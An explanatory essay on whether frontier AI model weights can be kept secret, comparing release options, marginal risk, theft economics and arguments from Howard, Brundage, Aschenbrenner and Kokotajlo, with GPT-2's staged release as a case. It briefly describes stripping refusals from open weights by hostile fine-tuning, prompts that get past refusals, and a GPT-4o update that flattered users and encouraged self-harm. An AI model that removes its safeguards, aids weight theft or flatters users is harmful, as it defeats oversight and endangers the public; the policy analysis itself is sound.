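# Whether the weights of a highly capable AI model can be kept secret, and what follows for releasing them

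## What model weights are and how a model can be released

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does. Anyone who has the file containing them and enough computing hardware can run the model. Some developers publish this file for anyone to download, while others keep it secret and sell access to the model over the internet. People who study AI policy disagree about which approach is safer, and the disagreement grows as models get closer to doing most of the intellectual work that people do. The weights of such a model would be extremely valuable, and people who misused them could do great harm.

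### How training produces the weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation arranged in layers. Text goes in as numbers, and each layer multiplies and adds them and passes the results on. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the numbers each layer multiplies by. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. Engineers also call them parameters and measure a model's size by counting them.

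Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the model's output is noise. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process with the next stretch. This first stage, pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, post-training, the weights are adjusted further using selected examples and rewards for good answers, so that the model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

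Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That money pays for the chips, data and researchers needed to find the weights, but the file holds only the weights themselves. Someone who copies the file repeats none of the work and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

### The size of the file and the cost of running it

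The size of the file is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. They would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte).

In the later stages of training, Moonshot trained the model to work with the coarser 4-bit numbers, and it published the model in that form, but the actual file is larger, at 1.56 terabytes. Runpod, a company that rents out computing hardware, explains why in its guide to the model. Only the 896 blocks called experts, which hold most of Kimi K3's parameters, use 4 bits. The rest use 16, and the compressed numbers need scaling factors stored beside them, so the average is about 4.5 bits. Files for smaller models are also larger than the multiplication predicts. For a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 27 billion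 parameters, it gives 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and 27 at 8 bits, while *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives file sizes that work out at roughly 56 and 31. The rule is accurate to within about 15 per cent.

A 1.56-terabyte file fits on an ordinary hard drive. Runpod tells customers to expect the download to take 20 to 60 minutes in a data centre. The same download would take about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit office connection.

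Running the model normally requires holding the whole file in the fast memory of the accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. Only 16 of the 896 experts work on any one token, and 104 billion parameters are active at one time, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. But successive tokens use different experts, so all of them have to be in memory. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a program for running models, Kimi K3 barely fits on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Eight of the older B200s hold 1,536 gigabytes in total, which is just too little, so an operator needs sixteen.

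Runpod rents out the eight-chip B300 machine for about $72 an hour, or about $630,000 for a year of continuous use. One machine can serve a small team, with a limit on how much text the model can take in at once. To serve many users efficiently, Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). The machines also need electricity and maintenance. These requirements put a frontier-sized model out of reach for most individuals, but not for a medium-sized company, a well-funded criminal group or any government.

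### From internal use to open download

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks ways of releasing a model on a scale, from systems that no outsider can access to systems published with all their components. A model's position on this scale determines what its developer can still monitor, change and withdraw.

A developer that keeps a model for internal use keeps full control over it. The developer can log every query, retrain the model or delete it, and the public may not know that the model exists. But nobody outside can test it.

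The developer may instead give access only to selected partners, such as auditors or security firms. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model, which it held back from the public because of the model's skill at cyberattacks (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). If partners use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can watch what they do, change the model and cut off anyone it distrusts. Giving partners a copy of the file is much riskier. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot see who passes the file on.

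With public hosted access, anyone may use the model through an app or through an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. The developer still holds the weights and can filter requests and answers, check identities, close accounts and quickly replace the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of its GPT-4o model after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

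Hosting a model doesn't fully protect it. Users find prompts that get past its refusals, and a rival can train its own model on the answers, which engineers call distillation. The weights can also leak. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

The next option is a download with safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, may supply filtering software with it, and attaches a licence. After release, the developer learns how the model is used mainly from download counts and what users choose to report. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The licence gives the developer some control over large, visible companies. For example, Kimi K3's licence requires a business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million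 a year to have a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A licence may have little effect on others. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence forbade.

At the most open end of the range, a developer publishes the weights with few or no restrictions, sometimes together with the training data and code, as the research collective EleutherAI did with its GPT-J model. The developer then has little or no contractual basis for objecting to how people use the model, and outsiders who have the data and code can try to rebuild it from scratch. Strictly speaking, a release is "open source" only if it also includes the data and code. Most models called open source are actually open-weight, meaning that the public gets the weights but not what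 is needed to reproduce them.

These steps are very unequal. Zhang marks a break in the scale where the weights become public, which seems the right place for it. Moving from hosted access to any kind of download gives control of the model to whoever downloads it, while the two kinds of download differ mostly in their legal terms.

### Why publication is final and safeguards are not

Platforms that host models, such as Hugging Face, can take one down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misuse. But people who have already downloaded the model can keep it, run it and post it elsewhere. When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it gave up the ability to roll the model back for all users, as it had done with GPT-4o four months before. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b's downloads at more than three million a month. If someone later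 discovers a dangerous ability or a security flaw in it, OpenAI can issue a warning and release a new version, but copies of the old one will still work.

Anyone who has the weights file can also remove the safeguards. Filters that check requests and answers are separate programs, so a user who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. Refusals are harder to remove because post-training builds them into the weights, but more training of the same kind, known as fine-tuning, can undo them. Developers have tried to make models that resist this, but Casper and colleagues report that in tests by outside teams, the best defences held for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Breaking even a model that withstood thousands of steps might take an attacker a few minutes and some tens of dollars. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes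 accidentally weakened a model's safety training.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects against hostile fine-tuning better than adding defences afterwards, because the fine-tuning then has to teach the model something new. Bengio and colleagues cite a result in which it was ten times as effective. But a model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them if given a textbook or scientific paper, and nobody has shown how to remove knowledge of hacking while keeping the knowledge that defenders need. For now, a developer about to publish weights should assume that some people will run the model without safeguards.

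### Marginal risk

Publishing a model's weights may add little risk if criminals can already get the same help from another model, a search engine or a library. The marginal risk of a release is the risk with it minus the risk without it.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) sets out a procedure for estimating how much risk is added by publishing a model's weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it in six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, assesses the risk that exists without open models, assesses the existing defences, examines the evidence that publication adds to the risk, considers how hard the added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and Bommasani applied this procedure to earlier research on cyberattacks and biological weapons and found too little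 evidence to say how much risk open models added. Their finding concerned the models of early 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

How much a release adds to what people can already do depends on which existing models it is compared with. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to Zhang, it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model and about the same as open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The release therefore added little on this test to what people could already download, but it made an ability that OpenAI could monitor and withdraw in its closed model available without those controls. A fair comparison has to account for this, because a hosted model is a poor substitute for a downloadable one if the user wants to avoid supervision.

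The baseline for judging a new model's risk also changes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, their own last model or a competitor's, and warns that total risk can rise unnoticed while each comparison looks harmless. If each of ten releases raised the chance of some harm by 5 per cent over the one before, no single increase would cause alarm, but the chance would end up 63 per cent higher than at the start.

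The most recent proposal, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), has the same problem. It would reserve the heaviest testing for open models that surpass the best closed models and require only light checks for those well below them. As closed models improve, a model that needed the heaviest testing one year could need only light checks the next, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

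### What open weights are good for

Releasing the weights also has benefits that hosted access cannot fully provide. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send confidential records to anyone. Users can adapt the model to a minority language, or to a narrow task such as writing up medical notes, without asking permission. And because a release cannot be undone, the developer cannot alter or withdraw a model that users have come to depend on.

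Researchers also benefit because they can examine the weights directly, whereas a hosted service shows them only answers. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Open weights also spread power more widely, since groups that could never afford to train such a model can build on one. Companies can also compete to serve the same model. Willison counted seven providers offering Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, though most charged the same price as Moonshot. The economic value of these benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models and had to infer their value from research on open-source software and open science.

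Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous. The decision is harder for a model that can do most intellectual work, because its weights would be both extremely valuable and extremely dangerous. Can its owner keep them secret when governments may try to steal them? If it can't, or can only do so for a while, should it publish the weights, guard them far more heavily, release the model in stages, or put off building it?

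## The argument that such a model cannot be kept secret

In July 2023 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued that nobody could keep a very powerful model secret and that governments would do harm by trying. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) replied to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models, and possibly licences for the companies that develop them. Howard's argument is about the case in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If AI progress stops early, he thinks such rules would be a shame but bearable.

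### Howard's argument

It has five premises and a conclusion about control.

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than a manufacturer can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee has to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service.
2. People with the full model can do far more than people with the service. They can fine-tune it, study and alter its weights, and use it to build better models.
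3. If AI becomes extremely powerful, everyone who competes for money or power will therefore want the full model.
4. Anyone who has the weights can copy them and pass them on for almost nothing.
5. Many organisations can get a full model. Some will use theft, blackmail or bribery, and others can train their own for about $100 million.
6. So the restrictions will fail to stop powerful models from spreading. They will leave full access with large developers, governments and thieves, and everyone else with the restricted service.

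Howard expects this to split society into haves and have-nots, and he thinks history shows that only violence undoes gaps of that size. He would instead let developers share their models and have governments regulate how people use them. People who did harm with a model would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. If criminals could make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, he would have governments secure the printers. Howard admits this would be a big job, but thinks it would be much smaller than policing the world's computers.

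The fifth premise combines two ways of obtaining such a model. A thief breaks the developer's secrecy, while a company that trains its own equivalent leaves that secrecy intact, so the developer's security cannot prevent it. For the cost of training an equivalent, Howard used an estimate of what GPT-4 had cost, and he foresaw the objection that costs would rise. He replied in a footnote that hundreds of companies could still afford a billion dollars, and that if they couldn't, theft would become the only way to compete. But expensive training gives people more reason to steal a model without making it any easier to steal.

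He also suggested that volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train large models, so limits on computing power would fail too. That looks less likely now than it did in 2023, because training a leading model takes so many specialised chips.

The sixth step also contains a tension. Howard counts everyone who downloads leaked weights from hidden websites among the haves, but if anyone can do that, few have-nots are left. The split he fears requires a leak wide enough to defeat control but still out of most people's reach. This could well happen for a time, because thieves profit more from a model that few others have. During that time, though, the restrictions would still keep the model from most of the people the regulator was worried about.

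### Earlier arguments for openness

People argued for spreading AI widely before they argued that secrecy would fail. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described a year of debate about openness, prompted partly by the founding of OpenAI. Many people in that debate feared that only a few would have the power to create advanced AI. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had said in 2015 that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had it to itself. This is a reason to share a model even if its owner could guard it perfectly. Howard shares the worry about concentrated power and also argues that guarding a model won't work.

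The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined Musk's reasoning in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, first released as a technical report in 2016. The paper mainly discusses publishing code, algorithms and scientific findings. Bostrom agreed that openness would make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI, but argued that it would also bring competitors closer together. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build once the rest of the system works, a developer with a long lead can stop and build it, but one whose rivals have the same algorithms may lose its lead to someone less careful. Bostrom judged that closer competition would, on balance, increase existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. He still favoured openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals.

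He also considered a developer that starts open and closes later. It would gain the early benefits of sharing and avoid the late dangers, but nobody could rely on its promise to share the final product, because it could change its mind.

### Zuckerberg and Aschenbrenner on theft

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg defended open weights on the grounds that closed ones are easy to steal, in an open letter that accompanied Meta's Llama 3.1 models. He was answering people who wanted American companies to close their models to keep them from China. He wrote that America's adversaries were good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies were far from able to stop such a theft. He concluded that closing models would mostly deprive start-ups, universities and small businesses of them. The largest Llama 3.1 model could indeed fit on a thumb drive, since its 405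 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each and one-terabyte drives were already on sale.

Meta had less to lose from sharing than its rivals did, since it did not depend on selling access to models. A year later its position had shifted. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, reported that Zuckerberg had written in a new post that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to choose carefully what to release. He had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a big enough change in capabilities might make release unsafe. His position changed because he had come to think that the models themselves might be more dangerous, not because security had improved, so the ease of theft could not have settled the matter alone. Meta had also kept open the option to stop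 releasing its models, as Bostrom described.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started from the same fact in June 2024, a month before Zuckerberg's letter, but reached the opposite conclusion. He compared security at the leading laboratories to that of an ordinary start-up and proposed locking them down, with data centres cut off from outside networks, military-style guards, strict staff vetting, and a ban on anyone running code alone. He thought companies could manage this only with government help. An expert he consulted said that if China made stealing the weights its first priority, it would probably succeed even against a company that had done everything it could on its own.

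Aschenbrenner thought the main thing at stake was the leading country's head start, because a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would let it spend six months making sure that a very powerful system is safe. In the short run he worried even more about algorithmic secrets, the discoveries about how to train better models, than about weights, because an employee can carry those secrets in their head.

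A few people draw a third conclusion, that poor security may be a reason to hold off building such a model. *Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, ends by suggesting that where security is obviously poor, companies may see that others will misuse a dangerous ability and decide that they shouldn't create it. Aschenbrenner expected the same choice to face a developer on the verge of superintelligence with weak security, which would have to go ahead and let thieves steal it, or wait and risk its lead.

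### What else each conclusion needs

Sharing, guarding and not building yet can't all follow from the fact that weights are easy to steal. Each needs something more.

The case for sharing assumes that defenders gain at least as much from the model as attackers do. Howard relies on this assumption when he writes that most people are not bad and that the world's best experts could study threats with the full power of AI behind them. The assumption is reasonable for software flaws, which a defender can find and repair, but much less so where one attack could be catastrophic. Bostrom gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and ruinously expensive to defend against. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the same distinction in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and would share technologies that favour defence while withholding those that give attackers the means to cause a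 catastrophe.

The risk of a catastrophe depends heavily on how many people hold the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. If 100 people hold it, the chance of a catastrophe that year is one in 10,000. If three million do, it is about 95 per cent. The honest majority lowers that figure only if it can stop the attack.

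The case for keeping the weights secret assumes that security will become good enough before a dangerous model exists, at a cost the developer can afford. It also assumes that the people with access to the model can be trusted with it. Howard's strongest objection is to this second assumption, and it would hold even if nobody ever stole the weights. The objection is that a company with sole use of the most powerful technology in the world could shape what people believe and outcompete everyone who depended on its service, including the governments meant to supervise it.

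The case for not building yet holds only if other capable developers wait too. If one laboratory stops because its security is poor and a rival with equally poor security carries on, thieves will steal the rival's model instead. Bostrom observed that the more competitors there are near the frontier, the harder it is for all of them to hold back. A pause also needs a stated condition for ending it, whether better security, better defences against misuse or an international agreement.

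### Who has the weights after a theft

Howard and Zuckerberg both move quickly from claiming that somebody will steal the weights to concluding that restricting them is pointless. But a state that steals a frontier model has good reasons to keep it from everyone else. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes how China stole many of the designs for America's F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property had cost more than $50 billion, and built a similar aircraft. The theft was a serious loss for the United States, but it did not make the F-35 available to terrorists.

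Stolen weights spread more easily than stolen fighter aircraft designs, because a thief can run a model on rented computers but needs a factory to build an aircraft. Each theft also creates another copy that could be stolen, and its new owners may guard it no better than the first owner did. Even so, a model held by two governments is very different from one that anyone can download.

Hendrycks and colleagues base much of their strategy on this difference. They expect rival states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that would give one of them a decisive advantage. Terrorists don't respond to threats in the same way, so the only safe course is to keep the weights from them. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the paper, puts terrorist-proof security ahead of security that would stop a superpower. If the aim is to stop terrorists, protection that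 fails against China's best hackers may still be well worth having.

### How long a secret has to last

Keeping a secret can be useful even if it will eventually get out. Aschenbrenner gives an example from the early work on the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how much graphite absorbs neutrons, found it suitable for a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement in early 1941, got it wrong, and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. With no published result to correct the error, the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered, and the physics was bound to become common knowledge, but the secret only had to last until the end of the war.

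An AI developer's secret may have a much shorter useful life. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of model. If that is still roughly right, perfectly protecting one company's weights would keep the capability scarce for only a few months, until someone else trained a substitute. Keeping it scarce for two years would require several companies to protect their weights and every developer of open-weight models to stay two years behind. The value of a shorter delay depends on how defenders use it. Software companies can fix many flaws in six months if they know what to look for, but the delay helps little if they don't start.

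### Whether high value pays for protection

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote his essay to rebut the view that protecting AI from the most capable states is impossible or would slow research too much to be worth it. He grants that such attackers have huge budgets and need to succeed only once, but points out that people do protect some extremely valuable things. No terrorist has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, and the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites routinely protect private keys that would be worth billions to a thief, while billions of people rely on those keys every day.

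According to Brundage, two features of weights make them easier to keep secret. Almost nobody needs direct access to them, since even a company's own researchers can mostly work through an interface. The file is also very large, so engineers can limit how much data leaves a data centre without stopping it from sending answers. If a data centre released no more than 10 gigabytes a day without special approval, for instance, a thief would need 156 days to remove a file the size of Kimi K3's. Brundage doesn't expect companies to keep many of their algorithmic secrets, which a person can pass on in a sentence or two. He thinks those leaks matter less, because a rival still needs chips to turn an idea into a model.

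The F-35 shows that value alone does not guarantee protection, even when a government is paying. Another problem is that the developer pays for security but shares the benefit with everyone else. Security hurts an AI company mainly by slowing its work, and Brundage thinks that a measure that halved the pace of research would be untenable for a company with close competitors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and the rest of the world another $50 billion. A measure that lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points is worth $500 million to the developer and $5.5 billion to everyone together. If it costs $2 billion in lost time, the company will turn it down, although the world would be better off with it. A model's high value will therefore get it protected only if governments subsidise or require some of the protection, which both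 Brundage and Aschenbrenner want.

### When theft pays

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which people act as governments and AI companies racing towards very powerful systems. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all the sessions. This suggests that people in such positions, including those in government, might attempt theft. It is little evidence of whether they would succeed, since the game's rules and facilitators decide whether a theft works.

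A thief who cares only about expected gain will try to steal the weights if *pV* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the weights to the thief and *C* is the cost of the attempt. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Thief and situation | Value of the weights | Cost of the attempt | Chance of success | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group, ordinary security | $200 million | $20 million | 2% | −$16 million |
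| State, ordinary security | $10 billion | $1 billion | 40% | +$3 billion |
| State, much better security | $10 billion | $3 billion | 20% | −$1 billion |
| State, much better security, far more capable model | $100 billion | $3 billion | 20% | +$17 billion |
| The same, but the state could build an equal model a year later | $8 billion | $3 billion | 20% | −$1.4 billion |

A state might spend $1 billion on an attack. Brundage cites a reported cost of about that much for Stuxnet, the American and Israeli operation that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

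The better security that deters the thief in the third row no longer does so in the fourth, because the model is ten times as valuable. To deter the thief again, the developer would have to cut the chance of success from 20 per cent to below 3 per cent, or raise the cost of an attempt above $20 billion. The strongest part of Howard's argument is that, as models approach the ability to do most intellectual work, security that was adequate for the last model can become inadequate even if no one has weakened it.

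The fifth row counts against Howard's argument. A thief shouldn't pay more for the weights than it would cost to get the same thing another way. If a state can train an equal model for $3 billion, and expects to lose $5 billion by having it a year late, then stealing the weights saves it $8 billion, however much the model is worth in total. So the easier it is to retrain a model, the less reason there is to steal one, and Howard's two routes are partly substitutes. Brundage's goal is to make stealing cost much more than recreating. For the most powerful models, though, the year's delay could cost more than the training. A model that speeds up AI research might give its owner a lead that a latecomer never closes, in which case the fourth row applies instead of the fifth.

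The formula covers one attacker making one attempt. If ten states each tried once, with independent 20 per cent chances of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 89 per cent. At 3 per cent each, it would be 26 per cent. The formula also leaves out retaliation, which makes theft less attractive, and the possibility of using the same hacking tools and recruited insiders for more than one theft, which makes it more attractive. Developers can use the formula only to judge when to expect an attack, which may still fail.

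### Whether better security encourages racing

Good security may be a cause for concern because a model is worth more to its developer if it can be kept secret. *Hot Take* compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would make money or gain a military advantage by training one, and only a philanthropist would pay for it. If nobody could steal a model, whoever reached human-level AI first could dominate everyone else, so companies and states would race to build it. Each improvement in security moves the world towards the second extreme and makes losing the race worse, because the loser can no longer catch up by stealing.

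The post acknowledges that investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI even though state hackers could almost certainly steal from the leading companies already. This is probably because theft takes away only part of a developer's commercial advantage. A thief does not get the developer's customers, staff or data centres, and cannot openly sell the stolen model in most countries. Moonshot AI gives away the weights of Kimi K3 and still sells access to it. If investors worry this little about theft, better security probably makes them less eager to invest than the two extremes suggest. Governments may worry more, since a military advantage disappears more completely when the other side has the same model.

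Near the end of a race, security could have the opposite effect. A leading company might have a model that can do most of the work of AI research, while its rival would need 18 months to build one. If the weights are safe, the company can spend some of those months on testing. If the rival steals them, the company has to assume that its lead now depends mostly on who has more chips, and every month of testing looks dangerous. This is Bostrom's point about closer competition, except that theft narrows the lead, where he expected publication to do so. The argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to be cautious rather than to extend it.

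Theft also lets each side learn how far the other has got. Theory only partly supports the view, held by some people, that this would calm a race because a government that can't see its rival's progress may fear the worst. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two firms develop a technology that becomes more likely to cause a disaster the further they take it. Neither firm knows whether the other would stop if it saw its rival stop. Quick news of a rival's decision makes it safer to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon follow. But it also means a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, more transparency can therefore rule out an outcome in which both stop early, which becomes possible again only once detection is very fast. When trust is low, every equilibrium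 of the model ends in disaster. Even where transparency helps, theft would be a poor way to get it, because the thief can also use the stolen model.

### Secret from the public but not from rivals

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, distinguishes keeping a model's weights secret from keeping secret that a model with certain abilities exists. The argument so far has mostly treated these as the same. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, will hide it for months while using it to build something stronger. He guessed that three to nine months typically passed between a new capability first appearing inside a company and the company announcing it. He expects leaders to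 want a longer gap because they would fear a public backlash, competitors and being shut down.

Kokotajlo expects such secrecy to keep information from the American public but not from the Chinese government, whose spies would find out. He cites the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from Stalin. With AI, a few dozen people would decide whether the system was safe, with nobody outside to check their reasoning. They would then control something that could help them take power. He thinks even well-meaning people would be tempted to use it that way, if only to avoid answering for reckless decisions they had already made.

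He used to think openness would be bad because it would set off a race. He changed his mind when he concluded that rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless of what a company announced. But he does not go as far as Howard. He would keep the weights secret so that terrorists could not get them, while having companies publish what their best internal models can do, explain publicly why they believe those models are safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access through an API.

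Kokotajlo's proposal addresses Howard's complaint about haves and have-nots without accepting his remedy. Howard sees a choice between the full model and limited access to it, and Kokotajlo's researchers would still have only limited access. They could find dangerous behaviour and tell the public about it, but they could not remove the safeguards or build a competing model. Whether that is enough depends on which part of the power gap is dangerous. It would help a public that needs to know what a company is doing, but would do little for a business that the company is about to drive out of the market. Kokotajlo accepts that some hostile groups would learn about new abilities sooner. He thinks people exaggerate that harm, because the Chinese government would mostly be reading what its spies had already reported.

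## GPT-2 and LLaMA: a staged release and a leak

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish its weights. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. GPT-2 could continue a given opening coherently for a page or more, but even on subjects that its training data covered well, only about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with faked or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. It also withheld the training data and training code, but published a paper and a much smaller version of the model.

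OpenAI wrote that some researchers could reproduce the model, but that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give people in the field more time to discuss the consequences. The company called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

### Nine months of stages

In May 2019 OpenAI revised its plan, as MIT Technology Review reported, and began to publish larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time.

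| Date of release | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | 8% |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November 2019 | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller GPT-2 models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Synced (2019) reported the final release on the day it happened. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days from the announcement to the release of the largest model's weights.

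Between stages, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of the model, how much human effort that took, what people were doing with the versions already released, and how soon others were likely to publish a similar model. It also shared the full model with outside researchers. By August it had four partner institutions, which studied whether readers believed the text, whether extremists could use the model, how biased it was, and whether software could recognise its output.

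The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the half-size model 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI took the small gap between the top two as a reason to publish the full model. But it had published the half-size model less than three months before, so comparing the two left out any risk the earlier releases had added.

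Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and got synthetic propaganda for each ideology. Such text was hard to detect. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. The difference matters because people write most text. Suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of text. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 human-written ones. At 99.9 per cent, it would wrongly flag about ten.

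OpenAI also looked for misuse and found no strong evidence of it. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company had seen no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. That is weak evidence of safety, since someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may leave no trace, and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. The evidence was probably enough for a decision about GPT-2, given how little the model could do.

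### Replications before the last stage

By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Most of the groups OpenAI named were cautious too. Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their own model, Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator.

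Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, nearly published a full-size copy of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, which he posted in June, he announced that he would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had never worked with this kind of model before. The project took him about 200 hours and €600 to €800, plus a great deal of free computing time from a Google research programme.

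After discussing his plan with critics, Leahy decided not to release the model. It had also turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's. His *Addendum* compares the two by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. On one standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's copy scored 109. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed its paper as closely as he could, so the difference came from training details that he had to guess. This supports the view that a company's unpublished methods are worth protecting along with its weights. But keeping those details secret may have given little protection, because Leahy believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them.

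Two master's students at Brown University did publish a full-size copy of GPT-2, between OpenAI's August release and its final one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing in *OpenGPT-2*, and Google again provided it. The students had no experience with language models either. They asked OpenAI for missing details and didn't get them, but they adapted the code for Grover, and their copy scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. They argued that OpenAI's strategy wrongly assumed the model was hard to replicate, and that defenders needed large language models because they were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

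The 264 days therefore overstate how long the capability was out of the public's reach. Ending the delay didn't require stealing anything from OpenAI, because the company had published its method and Grover's developers had made usable code available, even while holding back their largest weights. Restraint by most of the groups that could train such a model delayed public access by some months, but one group that disagreed was enough to end the delay.

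### GPT-3 and the move to hosted access

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was far more capable, and in 2020 the company offered it only through an API. OpenAI later explained why to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which was collecting views on open weights (OpenAI, 2024). It said that selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work, and that the API would let it respond to misuse. Because it was hard to predict how people would use the model, OpenAI also felt it was safer to start with limited access and broaden it than to publish weights that nobody could take back.

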